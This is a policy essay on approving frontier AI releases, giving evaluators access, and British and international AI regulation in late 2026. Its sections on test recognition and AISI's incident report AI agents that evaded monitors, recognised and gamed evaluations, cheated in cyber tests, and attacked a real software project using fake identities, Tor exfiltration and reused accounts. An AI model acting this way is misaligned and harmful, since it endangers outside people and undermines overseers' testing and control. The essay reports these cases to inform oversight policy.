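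Whoever approves releases needs expert staff. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 people and still lets qualified employees of the manufacturers do some checks on its behalf. Since 2022 it has required those manufacturers to investigate and report any attempt to interfere with these employees. An AI authority would also have reason to delegate, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. Britain's AISI has its own evaluators but no power to refuse a release.

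The developer also needs a way to challenge a refusal. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX included the evidence, the law the agency relied on and instructions for appealing to a federal court within 60 days. The US government published no comparable standard when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June 2026.

Approval would have to be much faster than in aviation, where certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. Even at five years, a model submitted in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, would be certified in November 2026. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 tests of each other's models, both had released newer ones. A useful review would have to be finished within weeks, and evaluators would need to start work during training.

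The law would also have to say what happens when the authority misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed authority will approve models without examining them. If the developer must wait, the authority can block a product by doing nothing. The law could allow a single extension, with written reasons, after which a court could order a decision.

Finally, AI models change after release. Aviation rules distinguish minor changes from major ones, and under EASA's *21.A.11 Scope* a manufacturer needs acceptable procedures for classifying them. Even so, changes can be hard to classify. The 737 MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, and the FAA calls the changes "major" on the web page about its certification process but "minor" in *Airworthiness Certification*.

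A small change to an approved chatbot, such as giving it access to a command line, may add more risk than months of further training. New tools and substantial retraining should probably require another review, but the developer could simply record corrections to the wording of the chatbot's answers. The developer would also need permission to fix urgent security flaws immediately and explain the fixes afterwards. Otherwise, it would have to leave known flaws open while it waited for approval.

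Checking that each copy matches the approved design would be easier than in aviation. The FAA audits factories because they can build bad copies of a good design, but a copy of a model's weights is exact. The authority would instead have to check that the developer runs the model with the safeguards it had during the review.

### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

No such authority existed in the United States or Britain in late 2026, but the companies had begun to give independent evaluators much more access.

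On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, the research organisation that had analysed the Hugging Face attack, company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the details of how it builds its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of those details because evaluators may also work for other companies.

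Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluation give METR access to the finished model and to information about how Anthropic trained it and how the safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This kind of evaluation is closer to how the FAA examines complex software than to asking a chatbot questions.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms with the three levels of access at Anthropic.

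| | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level (SecureBio) | A narrow subject, such as the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, middle level | More information | Their findings, without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, highest level (METR) | Roughly what an employee working on risk sees | Much the same as the middle level |
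| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope of each assessment | Their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic limits its redactions at the highest level to narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the negotiations.

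Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as companies do under the Accord. Neither METR nor any of the four organisations at OpenAI can stop a release.

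"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still find serious problems, but if they say nothing about a subject, readers shouldn't assume they checked it and found no problems.

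### Models that recognise a test

Unlike bacteria in milk, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a low bacteria count is that milk is safe.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that the situation was artificial in about 13% of automated test scenarios. In one conversation it told the evaluators that it thought they were testing it. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* (2025) explains that a model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly, so evaluators may underestimate what it would do outside tests.

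How much this matters depends on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.87%, which is close to the real one. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.1% and think the model is ten times safer than it is. The share of tests a model recognises is hard to know, because it may recognise a test without writing that down.

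OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Because evaluators often use that reasoning to find out whether a model has recognised a test, the two findings together are worse than either alone.

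AISI had the same difficulty in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examined a test where Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Its engineers did this on purpose, but a model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. The EU responded by adding tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI would be to build tests from real tasks and to examine records of ordinary use, including use inside the company. Approval should also depend on continued monitoring, since the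 authority will learn things in the first weeks after release that no test could reveal.

### Approval and the alternatives

The main argument for requiring government approval is that some harm can't be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or an AI agent has disabled a hospital's computers, a fine comes too late. Requiring approval also ensures that safety is debated before customers depend on the product. It makes the most sense if it applies only to the small number of models that could cause a catastrophe, and if the authority has tests good enough to identify them.

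Supporters of independent auditing without a veto can point out that the tests are not yet good enough to justify a veto. If an authority cannot say which results should fail a model, its refusals will look arbitrary and its approvals will give false comfort. An auditor who only publishes findings can admit uncertainty. Companies may also be more open with an auditor who cannot stop their product. But this approach relies on embarrassment to deter companies, and a company that expects to lose its place to a rival may release its model anyway.

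Liability lets the developer, who knows the model best, decide whether to release it, and makes the developer pay if a careless release causes harm. Officials do not have to predict the harm in advance. But liability works poorly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer or when nobody can trace the attacker.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This could mean paying for small utilities to repair their software quickly, or making sure a hospital can work for a week without its computers. Such measures help whether an attacker uses an approved model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

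They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, evaluation will be even harder, because tasks with checkable answers make the most convenient tests.

A government can combine these approaches. Resilience takes years to build, while frontier models come out every few months, so resilience can't replace checks on upcoming models. Compulsory testing with published results seems the better first step, along with a power to refuse approval over the few dangers that evaluators can already measure fairly well, such as the ability to break into computer systems.

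### Objections to approval

Approval would delay useful products, including those that help defenders. The delays need not accumulate, though, because a developer can work on its next model during the review. If a review takes six weeks and a developer releases a model every four months, customers get each model six weeks later but still get a new one every four months. The greater danger is that officials become too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but hardly notice a good product that came late. Fixed deadlines and limited approvals would reduce this danger but not remove it.

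Large companies might also use approval to keep out competitors. Lucy Powell, then the Labour Party's spokesperson on digital policy, supported licences for AI in 2023 but worried about "blocking out smaller players" and creating monopolies. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, the cost of a review should be fairly small. Small companies would suffer more if every business that adapted an approved model needed a new approval, so the law should exempt modest adaptations. The authority should also review applications in the order they arrive and choose the tests itself. Otherwise, the companies that can spare the most staff for its committees could end up designing the tests.

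A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face over the summer, because the attack happened during an internal test.

Aviation regulation addresses this in a way Smith did not mention. A manufacturer needs permission even to fly an aircraft that has no ordinary certificate. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the order that grounded the 737 MAX, allowed test flights only under special permits or experimental certificates. The AI equivalent would be a permit to run a highly capable model internally with access to the internet or without its usual safeguards. The authority would check how the developer contains the model and who monitors it. This would intrude much further into a company's research than a check at release, and developers would surely resist it. But a scheme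 without it would not cover the kind of incident that led Smith to call for rules.

A national authority cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing an open-weight model. It can forbid companies in its own country from selling or hosting the model, which would keep the model out of most banks and hospitals, but a criminal could still download it. Agreements between countries to recognise each other's approvals, like those in aviation, would help only among countries that want to take part.

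Approval could still give defenders time to repair their systems. If foreign open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones, evaluators reviewing an American model can warn defenders about an ability months before anyone can download a model that has it. The case for approval is strongest for American open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw one after release if evaluators find a problem a week later.

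## October to December 2026: Britain's attempt to lead and what other governments did

Smith gave the BBC two reasons for wanting Britain to lead on AI safety rules. He said that AISI was better at testing AI models than any other country's institute, and that officials in Washington see Britain differently from the EU. Constantin quotes him as saying of the British, "They are the best." The first reason is mostly sound, although AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. The second is weaker, because the White House had asked American companies only a few weeks earlier to withhold models from AISI.

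### What AISI can do

AISI has more money than similar bodies elsewhere. The British government pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers within six months of its launch and now describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

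The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, which drew on two years of tests. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but finding a general method took them several hours on a newer model, compared with minutes on an earlier one.

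In 2026 AISI found that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones at carrying out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Testing closed models before release would give defenders a head start of roughly four to seven months.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI was becoming a blueprint for other governments, and that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to Britain's approach.

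However, Smith was praising a Microsoft partner. Microsoft helped to fund AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping AI under human control, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements, signed in May with AISI and the American institute, that include tests of Microsoft's frontier models. Microsoft therefore knows AISI's work first-hand, but if Smith's proposal were adopted, it would also be tested by an institute it already works with.

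AISI's main weakness is legal. It has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out. British regulators also cannot test an AI system before release or stop the release. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in February 2025 that the government intended to make the testing agreements compulsory and that he was confident Trump would not object. Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

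### AISI's own incident

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

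In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

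AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour. But it had started on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

AISI made some avoidable mistakes. In a number of runs, badly configured instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved. It also had a warning in its own finding, published on 21 July, that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

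Some agents attacked even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions would not have been enough. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

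The model sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). If the model had simply been confused, one would expect errors in both directions. AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, because the errors all allowed the model to carry on with its task.

AISI has since tightened its control of internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other people affected. Smith wants the law to require companies to do roughly the same.

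The incident is compatible with Smith's view of AISI's skill, since AISI found the problem itself in about three days, while OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. But any government that makes testing compulsory will run dangerous models on its own computers and will need containment rules for its evaluators as well as for developers.

### The access dispute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

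The reason became clearer later that month, when OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models and Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

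Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim if a model is very good at finding software flaws, though Britain also needs to secure its hospitals and banks. The official also said this approach was US policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's letter saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Either the policy was new or the US government applied it unevenly.

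The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week proposing a single set of global principles for AI and a leading role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

The White House then reversed its ban. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays a report in The Telegraph that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The report appeared on 11 October, the day the BBC released Smith's interview.

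The reversal gives Smith some support, since a British minister could apparently settle the matter in private within weeks. It also shows that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of both the White House and the companies, because Washington can ask for a model to be held back again and Britain has no legal recourse.

Smith's third proposal could also use up the American goodwill that he gave as a reason for choosing Britain. Washington is presumably more relaxed about London than Brussels partly because AISI can't fine an American company or delay its products. If Parliament gave a British regulator the power to refuse a release, London would look much more like Brussels to American officials.

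### British policy in October and November

Narayan had treated regulation as a fallback in case the existing system failed, but he sounded firmer in October. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. The Telegraph expected him to announce stricter rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Later that month he told the BBC that it would be "totally inappropriate" to let "tech barons" do as they liked with the economy and society, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

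The Budget on 28 October mostly offered money, including the extra £120 million for AISI, which the Treasury said was meant for developing standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. If a law required developers to write incident reports, the unit would be a natural place to send them.

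Two parliamentary committees wanted that law. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that under the committee's proposals, high-risk systems could need approval before release.

In November the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade went further and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A new regulator would be able to demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

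The separation is sensible because a developer may share more with scientists who can't punish it, and AISI would not have to defend a refusal made partly for political reasons. The committee also wanted safeguards to apply during a model's development, which would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The government did not adopt either plan. It also rejected an emergency power to switch off AI models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Mondaq mentions only one dedicated AI safety bill before the Commons, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who wanted to prohibit artificial superintelligence. It had no government backing, and bills of this kind rarely become law.

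### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his own plan to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, for 2027. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

Burnham based his case on a letter from AISI about the use of AI to develop new AI models. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

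The business magazine Inc. Russia gives some of the figures behind the letter. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AISI also warned that developers increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own estimates. If it is right, a government that examines models only at release will often do so too late.

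10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for the Compact, three of which roughly match Smith's proposals.

| Smith's proposal | Closest part of the Compact | What the Compact leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Who may stop a system, and a duty to build the brake |
| Incident reports and victim notification | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A duty to tell the victim |
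| Government evaluation before release | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A check before release, and any power to refuse |

The fourth guardrail is that AI should benefit the public, for example through science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors. None of Smith's three proposals closely matches it.

The larger difference is that Smith asked for legal duties, while the Compact so far consists of principles. AISI was to publish draft standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, but these would be voluntary. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

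This order has some merit, because if Britain legislated alone, an American developer could release its model there later than elsewhere, or not at all. But a country that wants others to accept binding rules is in a weaker position if it has none itself. Britain could at least give AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, which would not require anyone else's agreement.

One binding measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, was further along. It would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As in data breach law, the duty would fall on the organisation attacked, not on a developer whose AI agent broke in. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, which Burnham said AI tools had made possible, he promised to pass the bill.

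### What "global rules" could mean

Governments could write global rules in several ways, and they differ in how much each government has to give up.

A treaty is the strongest form that global rules could take. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called in September for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Commons business committee also wanted an international convention.

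A treaty makes it harder for a country to back out, but it is slow. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. Negotiators may also weaken the text to get more signatures. For instance, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain, the United States and the EU signed in September 2024, lets each country choose how to deal with private companies.

Governments could instead agree on common standards and enforce them separately, as they already do in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks should hold. It has no legal power, so each member has to write the standard into its own rules. An AI standard could, for example, require developers to monitor every agent that has internet access during a test. Britain, India and the EU could each adopt that requirement and set their own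 fines for breaking it.

The weakness is that each country may wait for the others. Britain postponed its latest Basel rules to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. Governments would feel the same pressure over AI, probably more strongly, since they expect it to affect economic growth and military power.

Mutual recognition of tests requires less. If AISI spent four weeks testing how well a new model can break into computer systems, Australia's institute could accept the result instead of repeating the work. The developer would save time, and a country with few experts would get a better test than it could carry out itself. The institutes would need to agree on the tests, see enough of the evidence to trust each other, and know that the version on sale is the one AISI tested.

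AISI has begun some of this work. It tested models jointly with its American counterpart in 2024, and the two assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. It also has a partnership with Australia's institute and belongs to an international network that discusses best practice in evaluation. But recognising test results doesn't create a duty to test, and if a developer can refuse to hand over a model, other countries have no result to recognise. If every country had to accept another institute's verdict, a developer could also look for the most lenient institute.

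The Manchester Compact most closely resembles a set of common standards that nobody yet enforces. The G20 suits that approach in one respect, because the United States, China and the EU all take part, but its record on AI is less encouraging. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found that in 71 official documents the group never described AI governance in terms of competition or rivalry. But cooperative language commits a government to very little, and the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding. In 2025 the United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

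### The United States, the EU and China by December

Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November he had softened a little, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A voluntary Compact might be compatible with that position, but Smith's binding rules would not be.

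The Democrats' midterm victory improved the chances of a federal law, since they take control of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

The EU already had binding rules for frontier developers and was starting to enforce them. On 2 December it also began applying a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An agreement in Manchester would matter to the EU mainly if it moved other countries closer to the duties the EU already places on developers.

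China's public position was closer to Burnham's than one might expect. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and in its account of the meeting China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Burnham may therefore find it fairly easy to get a sentence about human control into the Compact, but persuading either government to let foreign evaluators examine its companies' unreleased models will be much harder.
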